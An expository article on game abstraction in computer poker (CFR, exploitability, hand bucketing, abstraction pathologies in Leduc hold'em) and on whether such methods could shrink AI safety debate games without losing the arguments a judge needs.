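# Game abstraction in poker solving and its transfer to natural-language debate

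## Games, equilibrium and the size of a debate

Game abstraction is a method for playing games that are too large to solve. A researcher builds a smaller game that resembles the large one, computes a good strategy for it, and uses that strategy in the large game. Researchers developed the method in computer poker, where Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, called it an essential tool of the leading teams. Debate is also a game, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The full game of debate is also far too large to solve, which raises the question of whether the poker method would work on it. Answering that question requires a fairly exact definition of solving a game.

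### A game small enough to solve by hand

Game theorists describe poker, auctions and many other contests as extensive-form games. Such a game is a tree in which a player's choice or a chance event determines the branch taken at each fork. Each path through the tree ends with a payoff for each player. A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player wins exactly what the other loses.

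Kuhn poker is a toy game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

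A first player who holds the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These are two positions in the game tree, but the player cannot tell them apart and so must play them the same way. Together they form one information set. A strategy lists the probability of each available action at every information set. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* gives the number of information sets in Kuhn poker as 12, because each of the two players can hold any of three cards and can face two betting situations with each card.

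Suppose a cautious second player bets and calls only with the king. A first player who knows this should bet with the jack. A queen then folds and loses one chip, while a king calls and wins two, so the bet loses half a chip on average, whereas checking would lose a whole chip. With the queen, the first player should check, which wins one chip from the jack and loses one to the king. With the king, the first player wins one chip by either betting or checking. Averaged over the three cards, the first player wins 1/6 of a chip per hand. This strategy is the first player's best response, the one that earns the most against a given, known opponent strategy.

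In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same expected payoffs. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium. The second player can guarantee winning at least that much on average by betting and calling with every king, calling with the queen one time in three, and betting the jack as a bluff one time in three after a check. The cautious player therefore gives up 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand compared with equilibrium play. This shortfall against a best response is the strategy's exploitability, which Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, regard as the natural measure of a strategy when the opponent's play is unknown.

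Exploitability is a worst-case measure. None of the cautious player's moves looks foolish on its own, and the weakness might never show against a timid opponent who never bluffs. The player loses 2/9 of a chip only to an opponent who exploits it. Equilibrium play is attractive because it leaves no such weakness. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that a player who has equilibrium strategies for both seats and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games but fails with three or more players.

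### Computing an equilibrium, and what it costs

The standard algorithm for games much larger than Kuhn poker is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program plays the game against itself repeatedly. After each round it computes, for every action at every information set, how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead there. The running total is the regret for that action. In the next round the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regret, or at random where no action has positive regret. The strategies can change a lot from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average approaches an equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that a player's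 overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can work on each set separately.

Zinkevich and colleagues also show that a player's average regret after T rounds is at most Δ × N × √A / √T, where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, N the number of that player's information sets, and A the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regret is below some ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by leaving the average strategy. Doubling the number of information sets doubles the bound, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Each round also takes longer in a larger game. According to *GPU-CFR* (2026), a round consists of two sweeps over the whole tree and an update at every information set. The 80-fold speed-up announced in its title helps, but it is less than two powers of ten, and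 the games that matter here differ in size by hundreds of powers of ten. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) assumes that nobody can enumerate the complete tree of a large game. Its program cuts the tree off partway down and uses a neural network to estimate the values below the cut.

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used the direct approach to compute a near-equilibrium for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. The game had 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after they treated deals that differ only by a swap of suits as one. The computation took 200 machines 68.5 days and used 900 core-years. The resulting strategy gives up just under a thousandth of a big blind (the basic stake) per game to a perfect opponent. They chose a thousandth as the threshold because someone who played 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day for seventy years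 could not reliably tell such a strategy from an exact solution. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker, so predictions about which games are too large to solve deserve some caution.

### Abstraction in three steps

Before 2015, researchers had to shrink the game before solving it, and they still do for larger games. Sandholm describes three stages. An abstraction algorithm, or a person, produces a smaller game that is strategically similar to the original. A solver such as CFR then finds an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. Finally, the program maps that strategy back to the original game and plays it.

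Programs can shrink a game in two ways, and often combine them. Information abstraction merges information sets, so the player must use the same probabilities in all the merged situations, even though a real player could tell them apart. In poker this usually means sorting similar hands into groups, called buckets. Action abstraction removes moves, for instance all but a few bet sizes. In Kuhn poker, if players must treat the jack and the queen as the same card when deciding, the 12 information sets shrink to 8. If instead the second player may no longer bet after a check, that player has no choice left there and the first player never has to answer such a bet, so only 6 real decisions remain.

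A solver can merge some hands and still find an equilibrium of the full game. Hearts and spades rank equally in hold'em, so a solver can treat two hands that differ only by swapping those suits as one, and an equilibrium of the smaller game is still an equilibrium of the full one. An abstraction with this property is lossless, and any other is lossy. Merging the jack with the queen is lossy because the equilibrium second player described earlier calls a bet with the queen a third of the time and never with the jack, and a player who has to treat the two cards alike cannot do both.

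Lossy abstraction can also introduce errors that can't be detected in the small game. If someone modelling Kuhn poker decides that betting with a jack is pointless and deletes the move for both players, one can check by hand that calling and betting only with the king is an equilibrium strategy in the reduced game, so its exploitability there is zero. In the full game, the same strategy gives up 2/9 of a chip per hand to an opponent who bets with a jack. Sandholm traces the trouble with abstraction in games to this source: the solver computes a strategy against an opponent restricted to the small game, but a real opponent can make moves outside it. Exploitability therefore has to be measured in the full game to be meaningful. The program also needs a rule, called a translation, for interpreting real moves that its model does not contain.

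### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a basic debate game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning.

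Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first answer would have chosen Bali without considering passports. After Alice's objection, the judge would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

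In the vocabulary of extensive-form games, the statements are moves and the verdict supplies the payoffs. Both debaters hear everything that the other says, so on the simplest reading there is no counterpart to the hidden cards and every position is an information set of its own. (Irving and colleagues add that limits on a model's capacity can make such a game behave as if it did have hidden information.)

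A debate is short because it follows one line of argument. The full case for a correct answer may be a tree of points, objections and replies too large for any judge to read. The judge reads a single path through it, and the idea is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

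A second example, also from Irving and colleagues, shows the mechanism more precisely. Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are below a million, and her answer is too high by one. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits that half in turn, and after about twenty challenges they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of checking all million.

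This works, though, only if Bob names a wrong half every time. If he once picks a half for which Alice's figure is correct, she can defend that figure honestly to the end and win the debate with a false total. The theorem behind the proposal likewise assumes good play. For any problem in PSPACE (the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes), there is a fast judge such that *optimal play* in a debate gives the right answer. Optimal play is a property of the whole game tree. The judge reads only one path, but Bob's challenge on it is informative because he could have made any other challenge, and would have if it had been better.

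Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the argument a developer might make for the safety of a system trained by debate. The first of its four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game. They note that this could fail if a model never tries certain strong counterarguments during training and so never learns to use them, and they write that they do not yet know how to rule this out robustly.

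*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a protocol in which the honest debater can follow one prescribed strategy and win with overwhelming probability whatever the opponent does. An earlier design, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy had some winning reply, and that reply could depend on the strategy in complicated ways. In the newer protocol the honest debater must still be able to carry out the prescribed moves, so the guarantee would presumably fail if one of them were removed from the game.

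### How large the trees are

Papers on limit hold'em commonly give its size as about 10^18 states. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the exact count as 3.16 × 10^17 states, with 3.19 × 10^14 information sets before merging suits. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any whole number of dollars up to all they have left, is far larger. The version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010 has 6.31 × 10^164 states. An ordinary CFR program would need about 10^138 yottabytes of memory to solve it (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

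There is no published count of this kind for debate, but we can make a rough estimate. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a debate has six turns of 100 tokens each, the number of possible transcripts is 50,000^600, or about 10^2819. In the table below, the figures for hold'em are Johanson's, and those for Kuhn poker and debate are calculated the same way, with a whole turn of debate counted as one move.

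| Game | States in which someone must act | Information sets | Complete plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| Limit hold'em | 3.16 × 10^17 | 3.19 × 10^14 | 5.37 × 10^17 |
| No-limit hold'em, 2009 rules | 1.38 × 10^51 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 2.75 × 10^51 |
| No-limit hold'em, 2010 rules | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 1.26 × 10^165 |
| Debate, six turns of 100 tokens | about 10^2349 | about 10^2349 | about 10^2819 |

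Most of those transcripts are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 2^600 sensible transcripts, or about 4 × 10^180. That is more than the number of states in the largest of the poker games.

The two no-limit rows suggest a more hopeful view. In both versions, a player starts with 200 big blinds, and the cards and betting order are the same. The organizers raised the stakes, increasing stacks from $400 to $20,000, but kept whole-dollar bets. The game tree grew by a factor of more than 10^113, but hardly any of that growth is new strategy. Johanson expected little benefit from a program distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000.

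Much of the size of a debate looks like this too. There are astronomically many ways to word the objection about the passport, and nearly all of them make the same point. If every turn came down to a choice among ten distinct arguments, six turns would give only a million debates, a trivial number for a solver. It is less clear that wordings can be grouped the way bet sizes can. Bets lie on a line, and a bet close to $100 has nearly the same effect as a bet of $100, but two sentences that differ only by a "not", or by one condition in a subordinate clause, can have opposite effects on a judge. Merging two such sentences would also combine both kinds of abstraction, since the speaker could no longer choose between them and the listener could no longer tell which one he was answering.

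Can a debate tree be shrunk as the poker tree was, and if so, would that remove the arguments the judge most needs to hear? Researchers have published very little that applies poker-style abstraction directly to oversight debates, so the evidence must come mainly from related cases where someone has shrunk a game and measured what was lost.

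## Texas hold'em cards: merging hands that play alike

Researchers have studied the merging of hands most closely in Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the players bet. Three shared cards are then dealt face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones. In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, the betting adds fairly little to the size of the game. Only 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision on the river, but a player's own cards and the shared cards can be dealt in about 56 billion ways. A solver can therefore keep all the betting sequences and merge only cards, which lets researchers test information abstraction separately from any simplification of the betting.

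### Hands that differ only in suit

A player can hold 1,326 different two-card hands (52 × 51 / 2). Suits are interchangeable before the flop, so only the two ranks and whether the suits match are relevant. That leaves 169 classes: 13 pairs, 78 with two different ranks in the same suit, and 78 with two different ranks in different suits. For example, the six ways to hold a pair of aces form one class, and the twelve ways to hold an ace and a king of different suits form another.

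After the flop, the suits start to matter. If two of the shared cards are hearts, a player holding two hearts needs one more for a flush, while a player holding the same ranks in spades does not have that chance. A solver can still rename the suits if it does so both on the table and in the hand. But four suits can be rearranged in only 24 ways, so renaming can reduce the number of situations by a factor of at most 24. *Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,428,287,420 remaining classes on the river, a reduction of about 23-fold.

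Gilpin and Sandholm turned this merging into a general procedure in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*. It applies to games in which the players see each other's moves and the hidden information consists of signals, such as cards, that the rules can rank. They defined a relation called the ordered game isomorphism, which a program can check from the end of the game backward. Two complete deals are equivalent if they lead to the same payoffs under any betting. Two cards dealt earlier are equivalent if their possible continuations can be paired so that the members of each pair are equally likely and equivalent. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that any equilibrium of the merged game converts easily into an equilibrium of the original.

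Gilpin and Sandholm's algorithm, GameShrink, makes every merger that the relation allows. It needs only the tree of possible deals, without the betting, which is usually far smaller than the game tree. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes in the deal tree, and Gilpin and Sandholm show that this is slower than linear growth in the size of the game. Lossless merging allowed researchers to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified game with one private card per player, two shared cards and a tree of 3.1 billion nodes. Sandholm describes the game as an AI challenge problem of the time.

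Two debate utterances can be merged without loss only if they are strategically equivalent, meaning that swapping one for the other never changes the result, whatever anyone says next. GameShrink's test is close to this condition. A program can run the test in poker because the rules determine the payoff of every complete deal. Running it on a debate would require the judge's verdict on every possible transcript, which nobody has.

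Texas hold'em was too large for this method alone. When Johanson, Burch and colleagues reviewed the field in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2013), the largest game to which anyone had applied CFR had 8.8 × 10^10 information sets, less than a hundredth of the number that remain in limit hold'em after a solver merges the suits. The lossless test determines only whether two hands are equivalent. As Fu and colleagues point out, it does not measure how different two hands are. It therefore separates a king with a three from a king with a two, although the difference seldom decides a pot. To merge such hands, a program needs a measure of similarity.

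### One number for a hand

The early measure for grouping hands was hand strength, which on the river is the probability that a hand beats a random opposing hand, given the shared cards. Before the river, a program averages this probability over all the ways the remaining shared cards could fall to get the expected hand strength. A pair of fours has an expected strength of 0.570 before the flop, and a pair of sixes has 0.633. The program can then sort hands into buckets by expected strength, for example ten buckets with equal numbers of hands in each.

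Two hands can have the same expected strength but very different possible outcomes. Suppose that, just before the river card, hand X always ends with strength 0.5, while hand Y ends at 0 or 1 with equal chance, like an extreme version of a hand waiting for a flush. Both have an expected strength of 0.5, so a program that sorts by expected strength will put them in the same bucket.

Merging two hands that each win half the pot on average does no harm if there is no betting after the river card. Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and the opponent bets 1.5. Calling costs 1.5 chips and brings the pot to 4. Either hand wins 2 of those chips on average, so calling gains half a chip with either hand.

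Now suppose that whoever knows which hand is ahead can make one more bet of 4 chips on the river. With Y, this is the player holding it, because the river card has either made or ruined the hand and we can assume the opponent does not know which. With X, a middling hand, it is the opponent, whose own hand is either clearly better or clearly worse. The informed player does best to bet every winning hand and half of the losing ones. One third of the bets are then bluffs, which is the rate at which calling 4 chips to win 8 breaks even, so the other player gains nothing by calling. On average, the informed player gets 3 chips of the 4-chip pot and the other player gets 1. Subtracting the 1.5 chips it cost to reach the river leaves Y with a gain of 1.5 chips and X with a loss of 0.5.

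A player who can distinguish the two hands therefore calls with Y and folds X. If the hands are equally common, that earns 0.75 chips on average. If they share a bucket, the solver's best option is to call with both, which earns 0.5. Merging them therefore loses a quarter of a chip per hand on average, and comparing their expected strengths would not reveal this loss.

Debate has a plausible counterpart, though no source makes the comparison. One objection may sway a judge moderately whatever the reply, while another with the same average effect is decisive if the other side has no good answer and worthless if it has one. A program that scored objections by their average effect on judges would merge the two.

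Poker programmers first tried to fix the measure by averaging the square of the strength, which gives more weight to hands that sometimes end very strong. The mean squares of X and Y are 0.25 and 0.5, so the program can separate them. Many programs combined the two measures, for instance by making five groups by mean square and splitting each in two by expected strength. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the annual poker competition, used such a scheme from 2007 to 2009. But the mean square is also a single number, so different hands can still have the same value. For example, a hand that always ends with a strength of about 0.71 has the same mean square as Y.

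### Comparing whole distributions

The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of final strengths. A program divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals and records how likely the hand is to finish in each, which gives a histogram. Johanson and colleagues compare these histograms using the earth mover's distance. If each histogram is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. To turn X into Y, half of the probability has to move from 0.5 to 0 and the other half from 0.5 to 1, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A simpler distance that compares the histograms bar by bar would treat a move from 0.5 to 0.6 the same as a move from 0.5 to 1.

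Johanson and colleagues illustrate the choice with four starting hands: a pair of fours, a pair of sixes, the jack and ten of spades, and the king and queen of spades. By expected strength the fours belong with the jack-ten (0.570 and 0.575) and the sixes with the king-queen (0.633 and 0.634). The histograms suggest a different grouping. Both pairs usually end near their average strength, while the suited hands usually end well above or well below it. The earth mover's distance is about 3.1 between the two pairs and also between the two suited hands, and between 5.1 and 6.5 for every other combination. (These figures are larger than the 0.5 for X and Y because they use a different unit for the width of a bar.)

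On the river no cards remain to come, so every histogram is a single spike and the earth mover's distance is just the difference in strength between two hands. For this round, Johanson and colleagues devised a measure that sorts the 169 starting hands into eight groups and computes a hand's chance of winning against each group. These eight numbers can distinguish hands that do equally well against a random opponent but very differently against an opponent with a high pair.

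Once a program can measure the distance between hands, it can group them into buckets with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every hand to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its hands, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. For the river in hold'em, k-means sorts 2.4 billion combinations into between a thousand and a million buckets.

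Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen had proposed a different kind of histogram in 2007. Their potential-aware method works backward from the river, first clustering river hands by their chance of winning. It then describes each turn hand by its probability of moving into each river cluster, clusters the turn hands by those probabilities, and continues back to the start of the game. The method can therefore distinguish hands that have the same distribution of final strengths but are settled at different times. If one is settled on the turn and the other only on the river, a player can give up the first one sooner. A later version that used the earth mover's distance became the standard. According to Fu and colleagues, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, used it.

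### Forgetting earlier cards

A solver can handle only a limited number of information sets, and their number grows quickly under perfect recall, the natural assumption that a player remembers everything he has seen and done. If a program sorts hands into ten buckets in each of the four rounds and remembers them all, it has 10,000 bucket sequences by the river. If it instead kept all 169 classes before the flop, it would have to remember them to the end, and could use only four buckets in each later round to stay near that total.

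*A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009) lets players forget earlier information about their cards. In some of its abstractions, a player knows the exact class of his hand before the flop, forgets it when the flop comes, and gets a new, finer bucket based on his hole cards and the flop together. The current bucket usually matters more than earlier ones. On the river, for example, a player mainly needs to know how strong his hand is now.

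Most of the theory no longer holds when an abstraction makes players forget, as a small game in the same paper illustrates. The first player says "left" or "right". The second player hears the word and can quit, which loses her 1 point. If she plays on, she forgets the word and has to repeat it, winning 2 points if she is right and losing 10 if she is wrong. She can avoid wrong answers by quitting on "left" and otherwise answering "right", or by doing the reverse. But if the first player knows her plan, he can always say the word on which she quits. No plan guarantees her more than −1, yet the first player cannot hold her below +1/2 on average if she knows how he chooses. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game the two figures would have to be equal, so this game has no equilibrium in strategies of the usual kind. CFR still runs on most abstractions with forgetting, but without a proof that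 it approaches an equilibrium.

Forgetting earlier buckets improved play in no-limit hold'em. A player that did so in every round beat an equally large player with perfect recall by 327 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and beat one about five times larger by 134. In limit hold'em, forgetting alone made almost no difference. It helped only when Waugh and colleagues used the freed space to add information about whether the shared cards made strong hands likely for everyone.

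### Twelve abstractions compared

By 2013, a designer could choose among several measures of similarity and between perfect recall and forgetting, with little theory to guide either choice. Johanson and colleagues compared the options in limit hold'em by building twelve abstractions of about the same size, 57.3 million information sets each. For the first three rounds, they grouped hands by the nested strength measures, by the earth mover's distance between histograms, or by strength against the eight groups of opposing hands. For the river, they used either strength or the eight groups. They built each combination both with perfect recall (ten buckets per round) and with forgetting (all 169 classes before the flop and 9,000 buckets in every later round).

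They then ran CFR on each abstract game for four days on a 48-core computer and played each pair of the resulting strategies against each other for 10 million hands. The six strategies that discarded card information from earlier rounds each beat all six that kept it. The best strategy used the earth mover's distance in the early rounds and the eight groups on the river. It beat every other strategy and won an average of 21.2 thousandths of a big blind per game.

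When Johanson and colleagues measured exploitability in the full game, this order disappeared. The best player in the tournament lost 282.4 thousandths of a big blind per game to a best response. The perfect-recall version of the same design, which it had beaten in their match, lost 282.9. Someone who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the alternating forced bets of half a big blind and one big blind. None of the twelve players had closed much more than half of the distance between folding everything and perfect play.

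Part of the cause is that each strategy had trained only against opponents limited to the same buckets. This is also why a finer abstraction can produce a weaker strategy. A variant called CFR-BR limits only one player and lets the other play a best response in the full game. With perfect recall, it converges to the least exploitable strategy that the buckets permit. Johanson and colleagues ran it for eight days on each of twelve abstractions. The table shows six of them, with figures in thousandths of a big blind per game.

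| How hands are grouped (early rounds; river) | Recall | Average winnings | Exploitability after CFR | Exploitability after CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested strength; strength | Perfect | −8.1 | 288.9 | 89.6 |
| Nested strength; strength | Forgetting | 1.4 | 358.2 | 94.8 |
| Earth mover's distance; eight groups | Perfect | −5.3 | 282.9 | 84.0 |
| Earth mover's distance; eight groups | Forgetting | 21.2 | 282.4 | 64.8 |
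| Eight groups; eight groups | Perfect | −23.3 | 330.3 | 105.5 |
| Eight groups; eight groups | Forgetting | 17.8 | 291.6 | 73.1 |

CFR-BR lowers the exploitability of the best design from 282.4 to 64.8 with the same buckets. So at least three quarters of the design's weakness came from training against an opponent confined to the abstraction, and at most a quarter came from merging hands. The top three designs under CFR-BR are also the top three in the tournament, in the same order. But CFR-BR needs repeated passes through the real game, which abstraction is meant to avoid. Its strategies also tend to lose slightly to the more exploitable CFR strategies in head-to-head play.

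Imperfect recall alone did not help. When Johanson and colleagues gave the best design imperfect recall but kept the perfect-recall number of buckets in each round, exploitability after CFR-BR rose from 84.0 to 89.8. Moving buckets from the river to earlier rounds lowered it to 64.8. So many betting sequences reach the river that removing one bucket there makes room for 9 more on the turn or 81 more on the flop.

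An abstraction can also discard too much of a hand's history. The potential-aware method describes a hand only by what may still happen to it, and Fu and colleagues calculated that it can distinguish at most 20,687 classes on the river, out of 2.4 billion, no matter how many buckets a designer allows. The only uncertainty left on the river is which of 990 possible hands the opponent holds, and many hands have the same numbers of wins and ties against those 990. A hand that was strong all along can therefore look identical to one that became strong with the last card, although the earlier betting may mean different things about the opponent. Fu and colleagues added each hand's chances of winning in earlier rounds to its description, which raised the maximum to 577 million classes. In a small hold'em game of their own design, with three rounds of betting, this method produced less exploitable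 strategies than expected strength or the potential-aware method did with the same number of buckets. They have not shown the same result in full Texas hold'em.

### Letting a language model choose the features

All of these measures depend on a program that computes the strength of a hand. For many games nobody has written one, and it is hard to imagine one for arguments. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) asked whether a language model could replace such a program, using only a plain-language description of the game.

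Their pipeline has four steps. The model reads the rules and proposes several features on which hands differ, each with a scale from 0 to 1 and a concrete description of what 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. It then scores every hand on every feature, in batches of 20 to 30. The program discards features on which nearly all hands score the same, and one of any two that are nearly duplicates. Finally, it groups the hands by their scores, using k-means. In hold'em, the model proposed features such as the hand's current strength, its chance of improving and its "blocker value", the degree to which a player's own cards make certain strong hands less likely for the opponent. The scores for current strength correlated closely with the computed expected strength (0.87 and 0.93), but the scores for improvement did not, so the improvement scores added information that expected strength leaves out.

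Li and Huang tested the pipeline on two no-limit endgames from the published data of Libratus. Each endgame begins on the turn and has about a thousand possible hands. Li and Huang solved each abstract game with a version of CFR, then computed the exact exploitability of the strategy in the unabstracted endgame. They compared the pipeline with buckets based on expected strength and repeated every run ten times.

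With 100 buckets, the language model's groupings cut exploitability by 64% in one endgame, from 0.98% of the pot to 0.36%, and by 60% in the other. With 50 buckets, the reductions were 26% and 18%. With 20 buckets, the model's groupings were 30% and 25% worse than groupings by expected strength. Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern for histograms, whose advantage over simple strength measures grew with the size of the abstraction. A plausible reason is that a designer with few buckets needs them to separate strong hands from weak ones, and finer distinctions help only after that. If the same holds for arguments, a debate reduced to a handful of clusters per turn would lose its subtle distinctions first.

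Li and Huang also tested a common way to group texts by meaning. They had the model write a description of each hand, turned the descriptions into vectors with a standard sentence encoder, and clustered the vectors. With 50 buckets, exploitability was 3.2% and 18.5% of the pot in the two endgames, compared with 1.4% and 4.8% for the scored features and 1.9% and 5.9% for plain expected strength. Hands with similar descriptions were evidently not hands that should be played alike.

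The older methods still work better where they are available. With 50 buckets based on the mean and spread of computed hand strength, exploitability fell to 0.5% and 2.5% of the pot in the two endgames, about half of what the language model's features achieved or less. The language model results also depended heavily on which model was used. Li and Huang used GPT-5.5 for the main experiments. When they gave the same prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, the groupings were worse than grouping by expected strength in both endgames, even with 100 buckets, and with Qwen-2.5-32B exploitability was two to nearly four times as high. They conclude that the pipeline needs a frontier model to beat expected strength. Both weaker models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how well newer open models would do.

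GPT-5.5 was presumably trained on a great deal of text about poker and might simply have repeated it. To check this, Li and Huang invented a betting game called ROVER Trials. Each player secretly gets one of 125 vehicles, which differ in power, grip and favoured terrain. The players bet once before the game reveals one of five terrains and once after, and the vehicle that travels farther wins the pot. Grip counts only on rough ground, and a vehicle on its favoured terrain travels ten units farther. Average distance is a poor guide here. For example, a vehicle with power 2 and grip 1 has the same average whether its favoured terrain is sand or ice, but on ice it travels 3 units in the first case and 13 in the second.

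Groupings based on GPT-5.5's features beat groupings by average distance at every size, by 8% with 5 buckets and 34% with 30. There was no clear difference between them and groupings by the mean and spread of distance. Llama-3.3-70B's groupings also beat average distance with at least 10 buckets, so a frontier model was less necessary here than in hold'em. The experiment is good evidence that a model can derive useful features for a game it hasn't seen. But the test was fairly easy, because the rules name the three settings and state what each one does, and Li and Huang designed the game so that a single average would do badly. They also inspected groupings for Omaha poker and Japanese mahjong by eye and found them sensible, but did not measure exploitability.

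Li and Huang list as future work a way to judge an abstraction that takes little computation and doesn't require solving the game. So far, only calculating exploitability has shown that the 20-bucket groupings were poor and the 100-bucket ones good. Someone who asked a model to group debate arguments in the same way would get readable features and tidy clusters, but would have no such calculation to check them with.

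### Limit hold'em without buckets

Limit hold'em eventually no longer required lossy merging. The near-equilibrium that Bowling and colleagues published in 2015 uses only suit merging. They describe the game as "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, and "essentially" allows for the tiny remaining error.

Two advances made this possible. The first was a faster algorithm, CFR+. In ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly for a long time builds up a large negative total, and the program stops choosing it until later gains cancel that total. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program can return to an action as soon as it starts to look good. The second was in storage. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues calculate in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that a straightforward implementation would have needed 262 tebibytes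 (about 288 trillion bytes). They compressed the data and spread the work over 4,800 processors.

The solution has about 240,000 times as many information sets as the abstractions that Johanson and colleagues had compared two years earlier. Its exploitability is just under one thousandth of a big blind per game, down from 64.8 thousandths for the best abstraction in that comparison. No-limit hold'em is so large that even after a 24-fold reduction, a solver still has to leave something out.

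## Leduc hold'em: when a finer abstraction gives a weaker strategy

A finer abstraction, one that distinguishes more hands or keeps more bet sizes, does not always give a stronger strategy. Waugh and colleagues showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* using Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough to solve exactly. Researchers who built poker programs had assumed for years that finer was stronger, because a finer abstraction is closer to the real game. The team that had solved the largest abstract game also generally won the annual computer competition. Nobody could check the assumption directly in Texas hold'em, because nobody could yet compute the exploitability of a serious strategy for that game.

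Waugh and colleagues call one abstraction a refinement of another if it keeps every distinction and action of the coarser one and may add more. A player who moves to a refinement can therefore still play every strategy that was available before. If solving the refined game nevertheless produces a more exploitable strategy, they call this an abstraction pathology.

### Six cards, seen in five ways

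Leduc hold'em uses two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns one shared card face up, and a second round of betting follows. If nobody folds, a player whose private card matches the shared card wins. If neither private card matches, the higher one wins, and equal cards split the pot. In the limit version, a bet is two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round.

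Waugh and colleagues gave the players five views of the cards. With the full view, a player sees everything the rules allow. With the view they label J.Q.K, he knows his own card but learns only whether the shared card pairs it. If he holds a queen and the shared card is a king, his queen beats two of the four cards the opponent might hold (the jacks), ties with one and loses to one. If the shared card is a jack, his queen beats none of the four. With the J.Q.K view, he knows only that he has an unpaired queen in both situations, so he has to play them the same way.

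The coarser views also merge private cards. A JQ.K player knows only whether he holds a king, and a J.QK player only whether he holds a jack. Both still learn whether the shared card gives them a pair. A JQK player knows nothing about his own card until the shared card arrives, and then knows only whether he has a pair.

The two players can have different abstractions. For each pair of abstractions, Waugh and colleagues solved the abstract game by linear programming, which is practically exact at this size. They then computed the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, measured in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet. A small bet is two chips in the limit version, so a player who folds every hand loses one chip, or 500 millibets, per hand.

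| First player's view | Opponent's view | Exploitability of the computed strategy | Exploitability of the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQK | Full | 219.3 | 219.3 |
| J.QK | Full | 126.3 | 126.3 |
| J.Q.K | Full | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Full | Full | 0 | 0 |
| JQK | JQK | 755.8 | 710.1 |
| JQ.K | JQ.K | 272.2 | 272.2 |
| J.QK | J.QK | 440.6 | 440.6 |
| J.Q.K | J.Q.K | 359.9 | 357.7 |
| JQ.K | J.Q.K | 274.1 | 273.8 |
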